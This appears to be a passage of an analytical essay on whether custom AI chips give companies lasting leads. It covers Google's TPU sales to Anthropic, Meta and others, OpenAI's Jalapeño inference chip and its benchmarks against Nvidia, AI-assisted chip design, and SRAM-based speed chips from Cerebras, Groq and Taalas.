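AIwire (2017) reported that Google had been using TPUs since 2015 but said little about them until April 2017. In 2018 it began renting them to cloud customers. Google therefore had exclusive use of the chip for about three years. Outsiders had to wait much longer to own one. When Google announced Ironwood, the seventh generation, in April 2025, TPUs were still available only to its own engineers and through its cloud, according to Nomad76's *Google Unveils Seventh-Generation AI Processor*.

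Google began selling TPUs outright with Ironwood. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that Google was selling the chips to outside customers, starting with Anthropic. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Anthropic committed to more than a million chips, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest. They also forecast that by 2029 Anthropic will use more TPUs than Google DeepMind, which develops Google's own models.

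Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its planned share sale shows how large these deals have become. The figures below come from Parekh (2026), *AI*, a newsletter article on Google's chip business, and Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, which covers the amended filing of 2 November.

| Anthropic's agreement | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
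| TPU systems leased through Broadcom, which helps design the chips | $161.2 billion | five-year leases |
| Further TPU capacity from Google and others | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 |

Parekh added up the figures in the original filing, in which the Google minimum was $114.5 billion, and concluded that about $400 billion, or half of Anthropic's computing commitments, depended on TPUs. That share is too high because it includes the estimate for 2028 to 2031. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that this estimate is not part of the commitments total. Without it, the share is about a third, and even that may be too high because the filing does not give the portion of the Google minimum that is for TPUs. The amended filing raised Anthropic's total commitments to $895.4 billion.

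A Broadcom securities filing also describes Anthropic's supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, on top of one gigawatt that Google agreed to provide in 2026.

Other rivals are also turning to TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October 2026 that Meta now uses them to run AI models for its services. Parekh writes that news came out the same month that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, although it also has its own chip on the way. OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to adapt its best models to TPUs. Oracle announced that it would rent out eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, making it the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them.

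### Tests by outsiders

By the time Google began selling TPUs, it no longer led in raw speed. According to XPU.pub, its Ironwood chip has about the same peak speed with 8-bit numbers as Nvidia's Blackwell chips and needs about as much power. Any advantage Google still had therefore had to come from cost.

Ibarra and colleagues published the first independent inference results for Ironwood in September 2026. They ran Qwen3.5, an openly available Chinese model, on Ironwood and on two Blackwell chips, the B200 and the newer B300. Ironwood's advantage was largest when each user received about 20 tokens a second. At that setting, it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. At 49% growth a year, those leads equal about one year and 1.7 years. Ironwood was only about 5% faster than either chip, so nearly all of its advantage came from its lower cost.

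The test had several conditions that affect how much weight the result can bear:

- All the chips used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process directly, and then they were ahead, with some loss in the quality of the answers.
- The same chips read each request and wrote the reply. When Nvidia's larger GB300 system split these jobs between separate groups of chips, it delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times.
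- The costs were SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a large buyer would pay to own and run each chip.
- Users waited longer. The first token took 5.4 seconds on average with Ironwood, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

At 100 tokens a second for each user, Ironwood's cost per token was 19% below the B200's and 34% below the B300's. The B200 was slightly cheaper in a narrow range of response times. Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for this model. Ibarra and colleagues expect chip makers to begin with models that suit their hardware, so a first result may make the chip look better than it would on other models.

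A second round of tests in November answered part of that concern. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) tested four models on long tasks in which an AI agent takes many steps. Ironwood was competitive on cost even with Muse Spark Open, which Meta had designed with GPUs in mind. On the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and a chip from AMD, with all the chips using 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's 4-bit results were better, again with some loss of quality.

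After Ironwood matched Nvidia's 4-bit results on Qwen3.5, Nvidia reacted within weeks, putting engineers and AI agents to work on its software through nights and weekends. Its first revised entry was still 1.64 times worse per dollar over most of the range, but Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could regain a slight lead. A lead that a rival can narrow this quickly with software is much less secure than one that takes a new chip to close. The Nvidia chips in both rounds were also from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia has begun to replace with Vera Rubin. Google's answer to Vera Rubin is its eighth TPU generation, whose inference chip can process 4-bit numbers.

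### Whether the chip gave Google a lead in models

Cheaper computing did not lead directly to better AI for Google, which was not ahead for most of the past decade. In September 2023, eight years after the first TPU, Patel and Kostovic (2023) argued in *TPUv5e* that Google's latest chip would let it run larger models than OpenAI's at the same cost and so help it "level the playing field". OpenAI had taken the lead using Nvidia's GPUs, which anyone could buy. Google later caught up, and in November 2025 SemiAnalysis called Gemini 3, which Google trained entirely on TPUs, one of the best models in the world.

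Google led Artificial Analysis's index of general ability for less than three weeks in late 2026. Its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. Twelve days later Anthropic, which uses Google's chips, released Claude Fable 5.2. By 17 November that model was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon, entered in third place on 18 November.

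One reading is that the hardware lead did not turn into a lead in models. Anthropic got the benefit of the TPU by paying for it, and a good model also depends on research ideas, data and the skill of the people training it. Anthropic's costs support this reading. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most of the rest to research and development. A chip that produces 50% more tokens per dollar cuts the cost of a token by a third. If that saving applied only to serving customers, it would reduce a bill like Anthropic's by about a tenth.

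However, the rankings are weak evidence because they don't account for what each company spent on its model, and the order can change whenever a company releases a new one. Anthropic's success also can't be credited mainly to TPUs, since it uses Nvidia's and Amazon's chips as well and describes Amazon as its main cloud provider and training partner.

The other reading is that the TPU gave Google cheaper computing and a secure supply of it, which a ranking by ability would not show. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task. That is the cost to the user, so it could partly reflect a smaller model or a thinner profit margin. The benefit of secure supply is easier to see in a company without it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported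 that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million.

The two readings are compatible. Google would probably have been a weaker competitor without the TPU, since it would have had to pay Nvidia's prices and wait for Nvidia's chips. But the evidence that the TPU strengthened Google's finances is much better than the evidence that it put Google's models ahead.

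### Why Google sells to its rivals

When Google sells the chip, it gives up most of its cost advantage over the buyer. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* repeats the September comparison using Google's own costs, and Ironwood's lead over the B200 rises from 50% to 77%. These figures imply that an outside buyer pays about 17% more than Google does for the same work. That gap equals about five months of the usual improvement in computing per dollar, compared with about 17 months for Google's advantage over a rival that uses only Nvidia's B200.

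The plainest reason to accept this is financial. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The head of Google Cloud called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to that growth, though *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) gives no amount. Google needs the income, because its parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other capital in the same quarter. Parekh notes that investors were unhappy with the cost and that the share price fell by more than 10%. This fits Christiano's argument that selling an invention helps to pay for the next one.

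Refusing to sell would also do rivals limited harm because they have other suppliers. For example, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI, although either side can end those contracts early. The TPU can even save rivals money without their using it. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its computing before installing any TPUs, because its suppliers feared losing its business.

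Google also earns money as a supplier and shareholder when Anthropic does well, even if Anthropic's models beat Google's. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and has offered up to $20 billion in further financing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* says Google may buy another $10 billion at the public offering price, though this would reduce the other financing. Broadcom has a similar interest in keeping Anthropic as a customer. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to that amount to lease the chips.

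Outside customers also help improve the software. Most AI developers write programs in PyTorch, a set of tools from Meta, and until recently they had to convert those programs to run on TPUs. Google is now working with Meta and several software companies to remove that step, and each improvement makes it easier for other customers to switch from Nvidia.

The main argument against selling is that TSMC can make only a limited number of chips, so a TPU that goes to Anthropic is one that Google cannot use to train or run Gemini. If Google believed that keeping those chips would put its models far ahead, the profit from selling them would be poor compensation. Its willingness to sell so many suggests that it expects no such lead, or that it thinks its rivals would find enough computing power elsewhere.

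## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, 2026

OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. Google now sells its TPUs to competitors, but OpenAI wants to keep all of its own chips. Richard Ho, who runs its hardware team, said in Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* that the company needs so many that he can't imagine when it could sell any. Roach (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, that the company had not ruled out a wider rollout later. For now, only OpenAI can benefit from any technical lead the chip provides.

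Jalapeño does inference only. According to OpenAI (2026), OpenAI designed the architecture and Google's partner Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip. TSMC makes the chip with a 3-nanometre process, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, works on the boards and racks. Richard Ho, whom OpenAI hired, had earlier worked on several generations of Google's TPU and on D. E. Shaw Research's Anton supercomputers, according to his Optica speaker biography, *Richard Ho*. OpenAI could therefore hire experience that both organisations had spent years building.

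### Why the chip keeps its data close

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. It then writes the reply one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's weights and the stored intermediate results for the earlier text (the KV cache). The speed of writing therefore depends mainly on memory.

Each Jalapeño package has six stacks of HBM4, the newest kind of high-speed memory, which together deliver 15.4 terabytes a second. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about half a terabyte when stored as 4-bit numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, a rack of 128 chips has enough memory bandwidth to read such a model more than 2,000 times a second. Real systems are far slower, partly because their circuits often sit idle while data crosses the chip or arrives from another one.

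To reduce the waiting, the designers divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own core and its own share of the memory. Data travels only a short distance if the software places each part of a model next to the core that will use it. A separate fast network handles the most common exchanges between cores. For arithmetic, the chip uses a systolic array like the TPU's, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, which draws on OpenAI's patents. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, add that the array can work on smaller blocks of numbers than the TPU's can, so it wastes less capacity on calculations that don't fill whole blocks.

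This design makes the chip harder to program. On most accelerators, the software schedules each transfer of data in advance. Jalapeño's hardware tries to fetch data before a core needs it, and when its prediction is wrong, the core has to wait. The code for a single operation can be about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI relies on Codex, its coding agent, to find versions that work well.

OpenAI also chose to run both phases of a request on the same chips. Operators of Nvidia systems often give each phase its own group of chips, which is efficient while the mix of work stays steady. But if users start sending longer prompts, requests queue for one group while the other sits idle. OpenAI gave up some efficiency on any given mix of work so that every chip could take the next request.

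Jalapeño is much less specialised than a Bitcoin miner or Anton because it has to run many different language models, including ones that don't exist yet. The first Bitcoin ASICs were 40 times as efficient as GPUs because GPUs had no circuits designed for mining. OpenAI had no similarly easy gain available, because Jalapeño's main competitors are GPUs that already have circuits for the arithmetic it does.

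### How long the design took

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out (sending the finished design to the factory) in nine months, which it believes is the fastest cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. Both figures can be right because they have different starting points. *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's account of OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, counts the nine months from when engineers began writing the detailed code that describes the circuits. They had settled on an architecture in late 2024.

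In *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, the analyst firm Futurum calls 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a chip of this class. Jalapeño took about a year, roughly six to 12 months less. If OpenAI meets its schedule, Jalapeño will have taken about two years from concept to first deployment. Google's first TPU, a far simpler chip, was working in data centres 15 months after the project began.

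AI models did several parts of the work. Ho has said that engineers started hundreds of AI agents in the evening to check the design for errors, adjust signal timing and shrink circuits overnight. The agents read the logs, worked out what had gone wrong and tried new settings. The interview summary in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026) credits AI with compressing parts of the cycle to nine months, which is a narrower claim than saying AI designed the chip.

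The measured improvements to the hardware were modest. Shan and colleagues report that AI assistance made the circuits for matrix arithmetic 10% smaller and those for simpler parallel arithmetic 8% smaller. Shrinking circuits by 10% makes room for about 11% more of them. Even if the whole chip consisted of matrix circuits, the gain would equal less than four months of progress at 40% a year.

AI made a larger difference to the software. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Codex, with one of the company's newer models, helped the team get three openly available models running well on the chip within two months. For selected parts of one of these models, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. The whole model did not speed up by that much, because those parts are only some of its computation.

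### The August 2026 tests

OpenAI published its first results for Jalapeño on 25 August 2026. It had run three models on the chip using InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, and compared the results with the best ones for two of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Every request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. OpenAI supplied all the figures, but Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory. They also confirmed that the models answered a set of mathematics problems about as accurately on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips.

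The table gives Jalapeño's results relative to the Nvidia system. The last column comes from multiplying OpenAI's per-kilowatt figures by each package's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

| Model | Nvidia system | Throughput per kilowatt | Shortest time for a full reply | Throughput per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 seconds against 1.80 | 1.11 times |
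| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 seconds against 5.99 | 0.83 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 seconds against 5.31 | 0.77 times |

Jalapeño was 1.5 to 1.9 times as efficient and replied 1.7 to 3.6 times as quickly. The throughput figures come from heavily loaded chips and the reply times from lightly loaded ones, so Jalapeño did not achieve both gains at once. Per package, the GB300 did 20% more work than Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that OpenAI published no GB300 comparison for GPT-OSS, the model on which Jalapeño had its largest efficiency lead.

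OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, so efficiency matters more to it than output per chip. Computing per watt is currently estimated to grow 40% a year, and at that rate a lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times equals 1.2 to 1.9 years of progress. At 49% a year, the current rate for computing per dollar, it would equal 1.0 to 1.6 years. Both are far below the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. The lead is probably even shorter, because useful inference work has been improving faster than these rates, which are for peak arithmetic.

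OpenAI also published a much larger ratio. Jalapeño had 104 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt when each user received 169 tokens a second from DeepSeek R1. On the 40% trend, that would be a lead of nearly 14 years. But 169 tokens a second was the GB300's top speed in that test, which it could reach only by serving very few users at a time. Almost any system that could go faster would have looked far better at that speed.

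The GB300's speed limit also came partly from the test settings. Nvidia's customers commonly use speculative decoding, in which a small, quick model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. OpenAI turned this off for both chips in its main comparison. In a separate comparison on DeepSeek R1, OpenAI turned it on only for the GB300. Jalapeño's lead fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times in throughput per kilowatt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in reply time.

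Two other choices could have affected the result in either direction. OpenAI divided by each chip's power rating, which leaves out the rest of the machine. Based on Shan and colleagues' figures for a full system, each Jalapeño chip needs about 1.25 kilowatts including its share of the host computers and network switches, nearly 80% more than its rating. In their own comparison, which used the power supply of the whole data centre, Jalapeño still led the Blackwell systems in almost all settings.

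The other choice was to use single questions of a fixed length. An AI agent working on a long task returns to the same growing text many times, which puts more strain on memory and on the software that manages it. SemiAnalysis has a separate benchmark for such tasks, but OpenAI had not published results on it. The three models were also older than those Nvidia and AMD were testing by then. Shan and colleagues note that newer and larger models are harder to get running on a new chip.

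### Comparison with Vera Rubin

Nvidia's Vera Rubin, rather than its predecessor Blackwell, is the right chip to compare with Jalapeño when judging how far ahead OpenAI was. Vera Rubin uses the same TSMC process and the same type of memory as Jalapeño. Nvidia sent the finished design for manufacturing in October 2025, one month before OpenAI did the same with Jalapeño. In August 2026, Nvidia was starting to ship Vera Rubin to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of its chip.

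*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts Vera Rubin's performance per megawatt at 5.4 times that of the GB200. On the 40% trend, this would be a lead of five years, compared with less than two for Jalapeño. However, in its detailed results the 5.4 is a comparison with the GB300, at 300 tokens a second for each user, a speed the GB300 could barely reach and the GB200 could not reach at all. Vera Rubin was only about twice as efficient as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as efficient at 200.

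Other comparisons give even larger ratios for the same machine. CoreWeave, the cloud company that ran the tests, reported ten times the GB200's tokens per megawatt, but it used the GB200's results from 2025, before a year of software improvements. Nvidia has claimed up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt for work by AI agents, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*.

The two sets of tests both used DeepSeek R1 with the same input and output lengths, but they differed in most other ways. Dividing 5.4 by 1.9 therefore doesn't show that Vera Rubin is almost three times as efficient as Jalapeño.

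| Condition | Jalapeño's main results | Vera Rubin's results |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens counted | input and output | output only |
| Power counted | rating of the chip package | supply to the whole data centre |
| Speculative decoding | off | on |
| Separate chips for reading and writing | no | yes |
| Hardware | first samples, in OpenAI's laboratory | engineering-sample rack at CoreWeave |
| Nvidia results used as the baseline | July 2026 | 2025 or July 2026 |

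Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with Vera Rubin by output tokens per megawatt of data centre power. Jalapeño beat Vera Rubin's July results, even though only Vera Rubin used speculative decoding. The two chips were almost level in output per dollar, and some of Jalapeño's savings came from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one.

Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño to gain a cost advantage when OpenAI adds speculative decoding, which they say makes each token three to five times cheaper. That estimate looks optimistic for busy servers, because in OpenAI's own tests the technique raised the GB300's peak throughput by only about a tenth, though it increased speed much more. Nvidia's software for Vera Rubin was also at an early stage, so Vera Rubin's results were likely to improve too.

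On this evidence, Jalapeño is probably about as good as Vera Rubin and may be somewhat more efficient. That is remarkable for a company's first chip, since first attempts usually perform poorly. But its lead of one to two years over Blackwell doesn't give OpenAI the same lead over Nvidia, because Nvidia had a comparable product on the way to customers before OpenAI did.

### What limits the lead

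OpenAI has few chips so far. In August it planned to begin deploying them by the end of 2026, and Broadcom expected the first to be in commercial use at Microsoft and other partners by then. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI and its data centre partners will be collecting reliability data through January. They expect production to rise gradually in 2027, with most output near the end of the year. By then, more than a year after the tests, ordinary improvement in chips will have matched much of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell.

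OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, or around 80,000 chips at about 1.25 kilowatts each. If the August results hold in normal use, these chips would do the work of 150 to 190 megawatts of Blackwell chips. The company aims to have custom chips using 10 gigawatts by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). That is a hundred times as much power and would take roughly eight million Jalapeño chips, though later generations will probably supply most of the capacity.

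OpenAI can't reach such numbers with a good design alone. Futurum notes that Jalapeño competes with Google's TPUs and Meta's chips for the same TSMC packaging lines, which join processors to their memory. It also needs HBM4 memory, which Nvidia and AMD use too. A more efficient chip helps with a shortage of power, but not with a shortage of packaging or memory. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that the company could ship significantly more AI chips but wasn't sure customers would have data centres ready for them. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's forecast took account of both the lack of sites and unreliable supplies.

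Jalapeño also can't replace the chips OpenAI uses to train its models. Tom's Hardware suggests that its fastest number format, which uses only 4 bits, may not be precise enough for training. Ho has said OpenAI is considering training on its own chips in future. But training now includes some inference, because companies train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Jalapeño could generate those attempts, which would free other chips for the rest of the training.

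OpenAI still depends on Nvidia, which has agreed to guarantee $105 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, according to TechRadar. OpenAI's finance chief explains in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company will keep buying from several chip makers because different chips are best for different work. TechInsights expects Jalapeño to lower the cost of inference and give OpenAI more bargaining power with suppliers. Those benefits are worth a lot of money to a company that serves more than a billion people a week, but they don't stop competitors from buying equally good chips from Nvidia.

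### Whether AI-assisted design makes leads larger

If AI can speed up chip design, a company with better AI might get better chips, use them to build better AI, and pull further ahead each time. OpenAI describes a version of this cycle as one of its advantages. The size of the advantage depends on how much AI improves a chip and on whether competitors can use similar tools.

AI has been doing parts of this work for years. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip. It places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. After training on many layouts, it could produce a new one in under six hours, and its creators judged the results as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google has used it for several generations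 of TPUs.

Other researchers disputed how good AlphaChip was. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that older techniques and commercial software often did better. Igor Markov, who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, argued that the original paper left out important details and fair comparisons. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not trained the system on other chips first and had given it much less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

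The reply is a good reason not to treat the San Diego result as a test of the system Google uses. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is evidence that it is useful, but not that it is much better than the alternatives. Even by Google's figures, AlphaChip's layouts for the Trillium generation of TPUs needed only about 6% less wire than those of human experts. Nobody in the dispute claimed an improvement that would put a chip years ahead.

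Nvidia's tools have had similar effects. Its AI system PrefixRL designs circuits that add numbers. Its best adder was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a leading commercial tool, and Nvidia put nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits into its Hopper GPUs. Another system, NVCell, redraws a library of basic components for each new manufacturing process. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that this used to take about ten people most of a year, and that the software could do most of it in a few days. Nvidia has also trained a language model, ChipNeMo, on its internal documents to answer engineers' questions and write scripts for design software.

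In all these cases, AI saved a lot of time but improved the finished circuits by modest percentages. A company that finishes a design a year sooner could in principle be a year ahead, which on the current trend would make its chips 1.4 times as efficient. In practice it would gain less, because much of that trend comes from better manufacturing and memory, and a faster design team can't use a new process before TSMC offers it. For example, OpenAI started from nothing and Nvidia had decades of experience, yet Jalapeño and Vera Rubin taped out a month apart on the same process and got similar results.

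Faster and cheaper design makes it easier for more companies to build a competitive chip. Coding agents also weaken Nvidia's protection from competitors by reducing the work of moving software to another chip, which used to take its customers years. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking to start designing its own chips. Tensordyne, a smaller company, has taped out an inference chip, also developed with Broadcom, that TSMC will make on its 3-nanometre process. Converge Digest reports Tensordyne's claim of up to 17 times as many tokens per watt as Blackwell systems, but this is a forecast made at tape-out, before there was a working chip to measure.

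Ricursive Intelligence could spread these methods. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded the company in 2025 to build AI that designs chips, and in January 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. It plans to help other companies design chips, including companies without large hardware teams. If it succeeds, its customers will get similar advantages at about the same time, much as the merchants of 1866 all used the same Atlantic cable.

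Leads could still get larger if one company had much better design AI than anyone else and kept it private. Futurum argues that few others could repeat OpenAI's nine months, because OpenAI had its own AI tools, detailed knowledge of its models, and a partner in Broadcom that had spent years developing packaging and networking. But anyone with enough money can hire Broadcom, and several of OpenAI's rivals have strong AI of their own. A company that designed chips ten times faster would still have to wait for the factory to make them. More than a year will pass between Jalapeño's tape-out and its first deployment, and about two years will pass before most of the 2027 output arrives.

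The evidence so far therefore suggests that more frequent leads of a year or two are likelier than much larger ones. OpenAI's next chip will be a better test, since the team now has a working design, better AI and experience of the whole process. TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* reported in August that the second version would tape out in the coming months. If that happens around the end of 2026, the two designs will be just over a year apart, which is about how often Nvidia already releases a new generation.

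## Chips built for speed on one model at a time

Google's TPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño compete mainly on how much work they do per dollar or per watt. A few companies have instead built chips to answer one user as fast as possible, even if each answer costs more. A rival with slower chips can usually catch up by buying more of them, but not when each step of a job has to wait for the one before. A lead in this kind of speed could therefore be unusually hard to close.

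### Why more chips don't always help

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction p of a job can run on N machines at once and the rest has to run in order, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and 90 of those hours are work that other machines could share. Ten machines finish in 19 hours, nine for the shared part and ten for the rest. A thousand machines still take just over ten hours. One machine that is 50 times faster at every step takes two hours.

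A language model's reply is a chain of this kind, because each token depends on the earlier ones. A data centre can serve more users by adding chips, but this does much less to shorten any one user's wait. Training is also a chain, because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the last. Developers can still use thousands of chips at once by basing each adjustment on a huge batch of text, which the chips process together.

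### How the chips gain speed

How fast a model writes depends mainly on memory, so the fastest designs keep the model's weights in SRAM, which sits among the arithmetic circuits on the same chip, instead of in separate stacks of memory beside the processor. SRAM is much quicker to read, but it takes up a lot of space and costs far more per bit.

The American company Cerebras makes the chip with the most SRAM. Factories normally print dozens of chips on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart, but Cerebras leaves 84 of them joined in a square about 21 centimetres wide. According to Cerebras, this chip has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which it can read at 21 petabytes a second. That is thousands of times the memory bandwidth of a GPU. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains that the factory prints 970,000 cores so that the wiring can bypass faulty ones.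 Each wafer draws about 25 kilowatts and needs its own cooling system.

A Cerebras wafer has little memory for its price, so a large model's layers have to be spread over many wafers, and each token passes through them in turn. The links between wafers are also slow. A current GPU package holds 288 gigabytes, and its links carry six times as much data as a wafer's. Xie and colleagues calculate that 24 Cerebras machines cost about as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300. The wafers would hold about one terabyte in total and the racks about 100, so the racks could serve many more people.

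Groq, another American company, spreads the SRAM over many small chips that do only inference. Each of its newest chips has 500 megabytes, so 88 of them match the memory of one Cerebras wafer. Software plans every transfer between the chips in advance, which avoids unpredictable delays.

Two other start-ups gain efficiency by fixing more of the design in silicon. Etched announced a chip in 2024 that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The company claimed that a server with eight of these chips could produce more than 500,000 tokens a second, but that was the total for many users, so it is little guide to the speed of a single chain. The chip would lose its value if another type of network replaced the transformer.

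Taalas builds the weights of one model into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. In February 2026 it reported about 17,000 tokens a second for one user with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta had released in 2024. Taalas says it needs about two months to put a new model into silicon, which is a long time when leading companies replace their models every few months.

### Speeds on current models

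OpenAI runs the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras machines. Koetsier, in *OpenAI Now Using Cerebras' AI Chips To Code*, reports that it generates 1,000 tokens a second, about 15 times as fast as before, and Xie and colleagues say it can reach 2,000. NVIDIA now sells the Groq 3 LPX, which is based on Groq's technology, and Artificial Analysis measured its speed at 3,431 tokens a second. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimated the figures for Blackwell and for Cerebras's newest machine, the CS-4, in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*.

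| Hardware | Model | Tokens a second per user |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | leading models | 100 to 200 (estimate) |
| Cerebras CS-3 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, about 120 billion parameters | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 3,431 |
| Cerebras CS-4 | leading models | about 4,000 (estimate) |

The speeds from actual runs are for fairly small models. Spark is less than a tenth the size of the full GPT-5.3-Codex, whose outputs OpenAI used to train it. In May, SemiAnalysis expected Cerebras to stay below 1,000 tokens a second on models with over a trillion parameters and room for a million tokens of text. Its August estimates were much higher, and by then OpenAI was running a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras. But SemiAnalysis also expected OpenAI to limit that model to about a quarter of a million tokens to save memory.

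Cerebras says the CS-4 has 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin chip, but claims only that it is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. This is roughly what would be expected from Amdahl's law, because once reading memory takes almost no time, arithmetic and the delays between wafers limit the speed.

A twentyfold lead in speed per user still equals about 18 years of progress at the past growth rate of memory bandwidth, well past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The lead resembles the Paris Gun's record height, because the chip's designers achieved it by giving up other things that customers want.

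The technical lead may also be hard to extend. D. E. Shaw Research kept Anton ahead by moving it to newer manufacturing processes, but SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's on-chip memory rose from 18 gigabytes on its first wafer to 40 on its second, but only to 44 on its third. The CS-4 uses the same wafer as the CS-3 and gets its extra speed by running the clock twice as fast, which takes nearly twice the power.

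### Whether speed has become more valuable

Some customers will pay a lot for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was at first 2.5 times as fast. Xie and colleagues report that this mode accounted for 80% of their firm's AI spending in April 2026. When Anthropic released the more capable Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers refused to switch.

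Faster chips help more on long agent runs, because an agent often has to see the result of one action before it chooses the next. If a task requires generating a million tokens in sequence, this takes almost seven hours at 40 tokens a second and 17 minutes at 1,000. If the agent also spends an hour waiting for software tests, the whole task takes about 7.9 hours on the slow system and 1.3 on the fast one. The fast system generates tokens 25 times faster but finishes the task only about six times faster.

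Agents also need a lot of memory, which the fast chips lack. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that nearly half contained more than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service then accepted. Cerebras and Nvidia deal with this by pairing SRAM chips with ordinary accelerators, which read the prompt or hold part of the working data. A buyer then has to guess years in advance what ratio of the two kinds of chip will be right.

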